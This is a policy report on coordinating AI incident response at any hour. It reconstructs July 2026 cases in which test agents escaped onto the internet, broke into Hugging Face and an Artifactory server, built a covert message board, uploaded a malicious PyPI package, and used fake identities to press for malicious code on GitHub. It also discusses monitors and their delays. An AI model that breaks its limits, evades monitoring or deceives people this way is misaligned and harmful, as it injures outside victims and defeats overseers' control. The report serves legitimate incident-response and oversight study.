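# Round-the-clock coordination of AI incidents between AI safety institutes, developers and cyber responders

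## What would a round-the-clock watch for AI incidents do?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, misuse or compromise causes serious harm or nearly causes it. Stopping one quickly can take several organisations at once, because the company that built the system, the government institute that tested it and the cyber agency that hears from the victims each know something the others do not. A watch is a desk that receives alerts at any hour, judges their urgency and brings in the people who can act. The need for one stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents under test attacked outside systems. (An agent is an AI model fitted with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or logging in to other machines.)

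Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the security staff of an ordinary company notice an intruder in their network. They suspect an AI agent because it probes dozens of machines at once and writes new tools when the old ones fail. They can disconnect their own machines, but they don't know which model drives the agent, whether someone directed it to attack them or it went beyond its instructions, or what other networks it has entered. They could call the national cyber agency, which can warn other likely targets but can't shut off the model. The model's developer may be able to, if the staff can work out which developer that is and reach someone there at that hour.

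### Who sees what, and who can do what

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. For the models it hosts, it can see which account sent which instructions and what the model did next, and it can suspend the account or halt the model. It mostly cannot see what happens outside its own servers, so it may see the commands an agent sent but miss the damage they did elsewhere. It also cannot halt a copy that runs on someone else's hardware, whether the developer published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a thief took them.

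AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Their staff's job is to provoke models into misbehaving, so they are well placed to judge whether the behaviour in a log resembles something a particular model has done before. It is less clear that they are equipped for live response. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the American centre's page on the NIST website, describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. The page lists guidelines, voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, but does not mention handling an incident in progress.

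Cyber responders are the computer emergency or security incident response teams (CERTs or CSIRTs) and the national agencies behind them: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in Britain. They hear from many victims and can warn others. According to the *Cyber Incident Resource Guide for Governors* (2023), CISA leads the effort to help victims, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supports both. A state only has to report an incident once, because the agencies pass the report on. CISA's draft national cyber incident plan (2024) adds a fourth line of effort, the victim's own response. It is not obvious where a developer whose model is carrying out the attack would fit among these four.

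A US executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so for now the two terms cover the same systems, and statutes keep the old one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the National Security Agency (NSA) now has a Super Intelligence Security Center. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on department websites, so anyone looking for CAISSI's contact details may need to search under both names.

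### What kinds of incident would reach the desk

The first is an agent that acts outside its bounds. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026), calls this an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys commands that a hacker hid in a web page.

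The same guidance separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent outside its developer's control breaks into another company's systems. A control incident can also involve no hacking, as when an agent moves money or machinery without permission. NSA (2026) gives simpler examples, including agents that bypass network restrictions or move sensitive data out of the system. The guidance also defines near-misses, which matter to a watch because an agent that almost escaped from one laboratory may escape from another.

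The second kind of incident is misuse by criminals or states, where the model does what its user asks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, gives the example of a state that runs an offensive cyber operation through several accounts with one AI provider. The provider can close the accounts, but the operators can open new ones or switch to a rival's model, so containment may need several developers to act on the same evidence.

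Raunak and Cihon put the theft of a model in a separate category, in which AI is the target of the attack. For a frontier developer, the worst case is losing the weights. The time to intervene is before the copying finishes, because afterwards the thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards.

The last kind is a dangerous capability found in testing, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. No one has been harmed yet, and the finding can usually wait until the next working day. It becomes urgent if the model has already been released to the public, or if the agent being tested has started to use the capability. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on emergency preparedness for AI, writes that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The October guidance does not fill that gap,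 because its practices are voluntary and are addressed to the organisations that train and test agents.

A stray agent, a criminal's agent and a stolen model can look the same from inside the victim's network, but different people can stop each one. Whoever is running the test can stop the stray agent, and the company that hosts the model can stop the criminal's agent. There may be nobody who can shut down the stolen model, in which case responders have to block its traffic and find the servers it runs on. So the desk has to do enough attribution straight away to learn which model is acting and on whose machines, though the question of blame can wait.

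### Why a reporting inbox is not a response capability

Governments have so far put much of their effort into making companies report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that people run together three different activities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them along these lines:

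| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After the event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Who takes part | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

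Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under a voluntary agreement. The Forum said in slides for the NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

A developer could meet every reporting duty and still do nothing to help the company at 3 a.m. The report may not be due until days later. The official who opens it may be a regulator who cannot halt a model and has no list of other likely victims, and the usual reporting channel sends nothing back to the people under attack. The Forum's brief explicitly warns against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond, and The Future Society, which wants governments to do more, agrees that "reporting is not response". The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so its requests for narrow definitions and generous deadlines deserve some suspicion,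 but this warning does not depend on that interest.

The Forum also says that deadlines set too early produce unreliable reports. That is a fair point about reports that have to explain causes, but an alert does not have to. It may consist of a few network addresses and a question about whether anyone recognises them, and the people on watch would want it early, even if incomplete.

The brief is weaker on who leads a response. It has the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead, with outside help as needed. This works when the developer knows it has an incident. In the Sunday case, someone with no connection to the developer finds out first, and somebody has to put the two in touch before the developer can lead the response.

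### The functions of a watch

A round-the-clock watch would combine seven functions: a known contact, intake at any hour, triage, authority to act, secure channels, a path for escalation, and practice. An arrangement can have some of these without the others; for example, an email address that someone reads only during office hours provides a contact but little else.

A known contact is a name or number that each party holds before it needs it. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on an exercise in its national Cyber Storm series, found that established relationships are key to coordination in a highly technical and automated field. Intake means that a person answers, or that a system wakes one. The Sunday company would need an inbound channel for affected third parties, which the October guidance advises organisations to open, though it doesn't specify hours.

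Triage means judging how urgent an alert is and what kind of incident lies behind it. Links between cases matter because one agent in ten networks is a different problem from ten unrelated intrusions. In November 2026, CISA changed its reporting form to help analysts rank reports and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). AI incidents still have no common severity scale. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to set their own severity scores and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until that work is done, one developer may rate an incident "critical" that another would rate "moderate".

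Authority to act is probably the hardest function to provide at night. A junior engineer will hesitate to halt a widely used model because doing so cuts off paying customers, some of whom may depend on it for serious work. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to draw up a decision tree beforehand that covers what they can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing. Responders may also suspend far more than they need to. Japan AISI, the country's AI institute, warns that they often cannot observe why an AI system acted as it did, and they may then misjudge how far the problem extends. The October guidance recommends a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, and mechanisms to block or terminate agents rapidly.

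All of that helps inside one organisation. But in a joint watch shared by developers, AI institutes and cyber responders, the analyst who sees the danger may work for a different employer from the engineer who can end it. The parties would need to agree in advance on triggers, which are conditions that oblige someone to alert the others or to act.

Secure channels solve two problems. An intruder in the victim's network may be reading its email, so the victim needs another way to communicate. A developer also has to be sure that a caller who demands a shutdown at 3 a.m. is genuine, since a convincing hoax would be an easy way to take a model offline.

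Escalation means passing a case from the desk to people with wider powers, such as a chief executive, a minister or a foreign counterpart. CISA's draft national plan describes coordination mechanisms and key decision points but states that it does not give step-by-step instructions. For AI incidents, the roles are still unsettled. More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on the resulting report, still lists clearer coordination and responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

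Practice exercises show whether the watch can carry out its other six functions. The professional association ISACA found that 71% of organisations had run no exercises for AI incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). The figure covers organisations at large, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers, which have more reason to rehearse.

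### What it takes to staff one

A week has 168 hours, so a desk open for 40 is closed for 128, just over three-quarters of the time. Keeping one seat filled throughout the week takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, assuming nobody is ever ill or away. If each person loses eight weeks a year to leave, sickness and training, they work 44 weeks, or 1,760 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the seat then needs five people. Half an hour of handover at each of three daily shift changes raises that to about 5.3. Adding a second seat, so that nobody works alone, doubles the number.

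An on-call rota is far cheaper. Six engineers can each be on call one week in six, sleeping at home and doing their ordinary jobs by day. The response is slower, though, because the person on call has to wake up, log in and work out what is going on, which takes perhaps half an hour in all. That delay is tolerable for many incidents, but less so when an agent is moving between machines in the meantime.

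The rota also depends on someone or something sending the page. An automatic alarm can do this when the problem appears in the developer's own systems, but not when the only person who has noticed it works at another company and has no way to page the developer's engineer. A staffed watch can take that person's call, but that doesn't mean all three groups should staff one. Separate seats at a developer, an institute and a cyber agency would take about sixteen people in total, and few specialists in model behaviour would want to spend their nights waiting for a call. One staffed desk with tested paging links to specialists elsewhere would need five or six people, plus the rotas behind it, provided that the people at the desk know whom to wake.

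## How fast did the parties find and reach each other in July 2026?

In July 2026, three organisations found that AI agents they were testing had attacked outside systems: OpenAI on 19 and 20 July, Anthropic on 23 and 24 July, and Britain's AISI on 28 July. Each time, somebody had to notice the agent, stop it, work out what it had attacked and tell the owners. Some of these steps took an hour and one took three months. A good contact list only helps once somebody has noticed a problem, so it matters which delays came from poor detection and which from not knowing whom to call.

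### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to find and exploit software flaws. It ran the benchmark on its own research network with its usual safeguards off. Some of the agents found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke in to get them. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July.

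The break-in fell on a weekend. According to OpenAI's August technical report, a Hugging Face production server first leaked its credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the agents first ran a command of their own there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of linked servers). About two-thirds of the agents' actions took place that Saturday and Sunday, according to daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the report that Hugging Face released on 27 July.

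Some of Hugging Face's alarms went off, but according to noze's summary, nobody connected the signals or raised their priority during the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", so probably on the Monday. The security team cut the agents' network access that day, about 58 hours after the first leak of credentials. The company lists among its repairs alerting that pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't describe the old arrangement, but the wording suggests that a serious alert could previously go unread over a weekend.

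By Monday afternoon the agents were out of Hugging Face's systems, but the company did not know whose they were. Three days later, on 16 July, it still could not tell whether they ran on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had broken or on an open-weight model that anyone can download. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and it published what it knew. It could not rule out that the model came from a Chinese company, a scenario that Schneier writes would be an international crisis.

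Accounts differ on when the two companies first spoke. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) used OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference to compile a chronology in which OpenAI contacts Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI's technical report dates the contact to 17 July and describes it as a customer's enquiry about OpenAI's own data. Reuters reported that the companies did not communicate about the hack until around 20 July (in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*), citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three people familiar with the investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them.

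Both versions could be true, since Wolf may not have counted a routine question from a customer. Either way, OpenAI reached Hugging Face within about a day of the disclosure. The enquiry failed because OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and neither company describes comparing evidence about the attacker at that point.

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the link between their investigations on 20 July, partly by luck. OpenAI's responders were investigating a break-in on their own network when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. OpenAI's report doesn't give the date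 Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it was before 17 July, one question in the first exchange might have revealed the link three days earlier. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's decisive alert came on Sunday 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet. An earlier one came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and used it to pass each other requests and hacking techniques.

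On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, but they may have taken the scan for normal behaviour, because scanning a network is roughly what a hacking test asks an agent to do.

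A week later, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. On Sunday 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and revoked the stolen credentials, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or see what it meant. Yet researchers had seen it in May, and on-call responders had described it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

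The June and July alerts came at weekends and OpenAI's responders investigated them, so the company could get people to look at a security alarm outside office hours. The responders seem to have lacked a trigger for escalating, such as a rule that if any agent is found outside its limits, the run stops and a named person is told. Without one, each group handled the part of the incident it saw as if it were a local problem.

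Even the successful response was slower than the agents. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, just after five in the morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, broke out of their container onto the host machine, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

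Full containment took even longer. Responders blocked the benchmark completely on 20 July. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but it found one more copy running on 29 July.

The week between Hugging Face's containment and OpenAI's discovery mostly harmed OpenAI. From 13 to 19 July the agents kept attacking OpenAI's research network, and by the end they had administrator control of one of its clusters. If the two companies had matched their evidence on 14 July, OpenAI could have stopped the runs before the agents gained that control.

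OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which scans the agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had already improved the monitor using what it learned from investigating this incident, so the test was easy. It doesn't show how well the monitor would catch an agent that misbehaves in a new way.

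Outside reviewers have checked little about how the incident was detected and how the parties notified each other. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to analyse the incident. According to Fortune (2026), it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, so their report stops six days before the alert. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and, as part of the same role, to assist its lawyers. The public evidence on detection and notice is still mostly OpenAI's and Hugging Face's own accounts and what unnamed people told Reuters. The two companies' timelines also don't fully agree. Hugging Face reports that the agents were running commands from 04:01 UTC on 9 July on the outside server they used to launch the attack, while OpenAI's first entry for code running there is at 08:30.

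Other services besides Hugging Face also needed to be notified. On 28 July, eight days after identifying its own agents as the attackers, OpenAI (2026) wrote in an update to its first disclosure that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident. It said it would continue to notify the owners of such services. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, learned of the first flaw much sooner, on 6 July, one day after responders found the takeover. Software companies have an established routine for reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, but there seems to have been no comparable routine for telling an outside party that your agent has entered their account.

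### The guardrails that blocked the investigators

When Hugging Face tried to use AI to work out what the agents had done, safety filters blocked its requests. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first used leading models through their developers' commercial services. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the services' filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. noze, drawing on Hugging Face's July timeline, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

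Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers. With it, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. The agents had scrambled much of what they stole, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after reproducing the agents' key. Without this analysis, the company could not have been sure it had changed the right passwords.

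Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. It says the workaround had the advantage of keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own systems. It concludes that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident. That is sensible advice for an AI company, but a hospital or a small manufacturer in the same position would probably have neither the servers to run such a model nor anyone who knew how to set one up at short notice.

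Developers can make exceptions for people they trust. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which helps security teams use its models for defence. By then the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for eight days. For such an exception to help in the first few hours, someone at the developer would have to be able to grant it at night.

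### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing transcripts of its own cyber tests. It began the review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all such tests the same day, when some transcripts suggested that its model Claude had reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The review covered 141,006 test runs (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

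The earliest activity dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, had also missed it, as had the two victims that Anthropic reached. The activity was possible because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was a simulation without internet access. Anthropic admits that live monitoring of the logs, or a more thorough reading afterwards, could have exposed the problem sooner.

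One outside party responded quickly, though it didn't know what it was dealing with. In one of the incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after roughly an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Claude continued its test after the removal, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that the removal alerted Anthropic or Irregular.

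Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. It does not explain the delay. The delay is easier to defend than it would be during a live attack, because Anthropic's tests had already stopped. But Claude had got into the victims' systems through weak passwords and other basic flaws, which other intruders could have used over the weekend. In the most serious case, Claude had obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.

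Two of the victims answered, but Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on Thursday 30 July. This is the clearest case of a missing contact among the July delays, because Anthropic knew what had happened and to whom, but could not get through for at least three days.

### AISI's incident

AISI moved fastest once it had an alert. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where many programmers keep their code. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

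AISI had everything it needed in-house: the alarm, the logs and the ability to shut the agents down. It also knew from the start whose agents they were. Hugging Face had only an alarm and half of the logs.

The agents had been misbehaving since Saturday 25 July. The alarm came from general security monitoring because AISI had built nothing to watch the tests as they ran. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's report mentions no warning from either developer.

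People outside the test had also become suspicious. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code, even though the agent had created fake identities to press for its approval. A member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment. Neither had an obvious way to find out that the accounts belonged to a British government test, or to tell anyone who could switch it off.

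On Friday 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during tests with its usual safeguards off and an open internet connection. AISI was preparing or already running tests of the same model under similar conditions, and its agents began to act outside their limits the next day. Neither organisation's public account mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI during that time, and Anthropic did not publish its findings until 30 July. A warning that Friday might have led AISI to close the connection before the weekend. Anthropic may have sent one, and AISI may have judged its own set-up to be different because it had opened the connection on purpose.

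AISI notified GitHub before it published its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and alert the users it had contacted. AISI doesn't say when it notified GitHub, so the notice could have taken anywhere from a few hours to a week. It also doesn't say when it told Anthropic or OpenAI, though it says it is working closely with both.

### Which delays a phone call could have shortened

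In the table, attribution means connecting the attack to a particular organisation's agent. OpenAI's intervals start on 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and Hugging Face's start on 11 July, when credentials first leaked.

| | Start to detection | Detection to containment | Containment to attribution | Attribution to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (victim) | About 2 days | Apparently the same day, 13 July | 7 days | Same day, 20 July |
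| OpenAI (source) | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours until it began to stop the runs | About 1 day | Same day, 20 July |
| Anthropic | About 3 months | Same day, 23 July | 1 day | 3 days for two victims; third not reached after 6 days |
| AISI | About 3 days | About 1 hour | None, as AISI ran the agents | Up to 7 days for GitHub |

The longest delays came from weak detection. For three months, nobody at Anthropic, at Irregular or, as far as anyone knows, among the victims had an alert to pass on, so a contact list could not have helped. The same is true of AISI's three-day delay. OpenAI's delay of eleven and a half days came only partly from weak detection. Its tools missed the escape of 8 July, but its staff had already seen the same kind of behaviour three times, and that information was not passed from one team to another.

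Missing contacts explain less of the total, but they account for some of the delays that are easiest to fix. From 13 July, Hugging Face knew its attacker was an AI agent, but it had no desk where it could ask every developer at once whether the agent was theirs. It published a blog post instead. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after that post appeared, which fits OpenAI's account of the match on 20 July. Publishing worked as an alert, but it took a week and depended on the right people at OpenAI making the connection.

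### When governments heard

Hugging Face is the only party known to have gone to the authorities early. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The FBI declined to comment.

The next dated sign of official knowledge came a week later, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the incident public. A White House official told Reuters that day that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing on it. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) doesn't say who briefed him or when.

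No public evidence shows when CISA, the American AI institute (then still called CAISI) or Britain's NCSC learned of the Hugging Face intrusion or of Anthropic's three incidents. They may have heard privately, and the FBI may have passed the report on to CISA. But in the section of its technical report on the initial response, OpenAI lists lawyers, CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, and no government body. Anthropic's account mentions none either. The law may not have required either company to tell anyone, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests of OpenAI's case.

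In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank IAPS urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had any protocol for reporting such an incident to law enforcement or government, and whether OpenAI had followed it. The incident response plan in OpenAI's August report provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but does not mention governments. Congress seems to have been relying on public information too. On 31 July, the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity sent a letter requesting a briefing. The letter, posted by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cited only press reports and OpenAI's own posts in its footnotes.

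National and sector responders were in much the same position. Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, posted a summary of Hugging Face's disclosure on 21 July, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). OT-ISAC is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which organisations in one sector exchange threat information, in this case about industrial control systems. On 24 July it sent its members a notice, *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), with the priority "informational". Both notices followed the companies' public statements, and there is no sign that either body received a direct warning while the agents were active.

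In AISI's case, part of the British government knew about the incident on the first morning, because AISI is a government body. It is unclear from AISI's report whether the country's cyber responders at NCSC also learned of it that day. The report mentions NCSC only as a source of security advice for businesses, and gives no date on which AISI told NCSC about the incident.

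## Who is on call at night and at weekends today?

Few organisations publish their duty hours, but outsiders learned from the July incidents how two companies had handled weekend alerts. OpenAI's on-call staff had investigated alerts on a Saturday and a Sunday in the weeks before the incidents, while Hugging Face's security team apparently did not act on its own weekend alerts until the Monday. Most of what is known about the developers comes from their answers to a questionnaire, and the AI institutes have published even less. National cyber agencies publish more because they want victims to call them.

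### What developers have disclosed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. One of its measures covers serious incident reporting and notices to governments. In the Winter 2025 edition, it found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. For the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, it listed only legal duties, such as reporting unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities.

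Two of the eight companies described some cover outside office hours. OpenAI said it had response leads, thresholds for escalation and "on-call rotations across functions". Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, reported a duty roster that runs day and night, a named incident commander, and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies.

Some of these answers are better supported than others. The questionnaire listed five elements of an emergency response, and Z.ai simply ticked all five. OpenAI ticked none and wrote its own answer. It claimed less but gave an example from 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The answer doesn't specify which functions have a rota or how quickly the person on call has to respond.

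The next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July but stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attacks. OpenAI's answer on emergency response is almost word for word the same as before. OpenAI replied that it had no written requirement to notify outside bodies.

Anthropic had more to report than in the previous edition. Under its February 2026 compliance framework, staff notify an "AI Incident Commander" and assemble a response team with subject experts. The institute's summary doesn't give the commander's hours. Anthropic ticked none of the options on the question that mentioned a 24-hour roster and sent links to its general policies, so it is unclear whether it has one.

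Google DeepMind and Meta returned the questionnaire, but the published version shows no answer from either on emergency response. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to the public. Meta says it would update a risk report after a major incident. Neither commitment provides an emergency contact. Google and Meta run services that billions of people use at all hours, so they must have engineers on call. It is less clear whether those engineers could quickly reach someone with authority over a frontier model. xAI and the French company Mistral did not return the questionnaire, and the institute found no relevant commitments from either.

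Z.ai therefore makes the fullest claim to night cover of any company in the index, but it has published no safety framework, so outsiders have little to check the claim against. Z.ai also reports that it can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. Its on-call staff can't do that to an open-weight copy on someone else's hardware, such as the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face ran in July.

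### Security staff and people who know the model

A security engineer on a night call can find out which machine is sending the traffic and cut it off. But the engineer may need someone who knows the model and the test to judge whether an agent has gone beyond what its test asked. OpenAI's on-call staff came across the agents' message board in June and advised that the run could continue, but they may not have been the right people to make that judgment.

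According to LLMBase's summary of a post that OpenAI published in March 2026, OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams both investigate alerts from the monitor of its internal coding agents. This doesn't mean that both teams are available at night. Over the monitoring period, about 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. A researcher who had to get up for every moderate alert would soon stop taking them seriously, so a night rota needs a way to filter them first.

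OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers before the human response. These are, in order, activation probes (detectors that read a model's internal signals), an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Even when a person reviews an alert quickly, stopping the agent can take much longer. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. Since someone was already reviewing the case, the delay didn't come from waking anyone up. The reviewer may have needed to work out what the agent was doing, or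 to find someone who could authorise a stop. In July, the agents inside Hugging Face went from one machine to control of several clusters in less than 13 hours, and a 2.5-hour delay would have covered about a fifth of that time.

OpenAI's published process for its safety and alignment teams runs on office hours. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will disclose cases of bad behaviour by its models, which any employee can flag for those teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Six business days always span a weekend, so even the faster track can take eight calendar days or more. Complex cases that involve third parties generally take longer.

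These are deadlines for telling the public. OpenAI may warn a victim much sooner, and it says it may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends. But the framework is the most detailed account of how OpenAI's alignment staff handle a concern, and it wasn't designed for cases that need action overnight.

Hugging Face has described its new arrangement more plainly than most developers have described theirs. It says an AI system picks out the signals that seem to matter from its security data, and that since July a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day. This is an on-call rota for security staff, who could not have learned from it whose agent was in their network. Outsiders can email security concerns to the company, but Hugging Face doesn't say whether a message sent on a Saturday night would page anyone.

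### Whether the alarm goes off

An on-call rota only helps if something alerts the person on call. Anthropic's tests in the spring went wrong for about three months without an alert, and its later monitoring may also have been weaker than it looked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, in which a system reviews a model's actions afterwards, from measures that block an action. If the review comes hours later, the person it alerts will be dealing with damage already done.

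METR reviewed the part of that report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm as low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited and less because of its safeguards. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

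The three reviewers, who call their review relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They are therefore unlikely to have exaggerated the weakness to please anyone. Since the examples remain secret, outsiders can't tell whether the monitoring tends to miss bad behaviour or to catch it late. More people on call would help only if the monitoring catches it late but still leaves them time to act.

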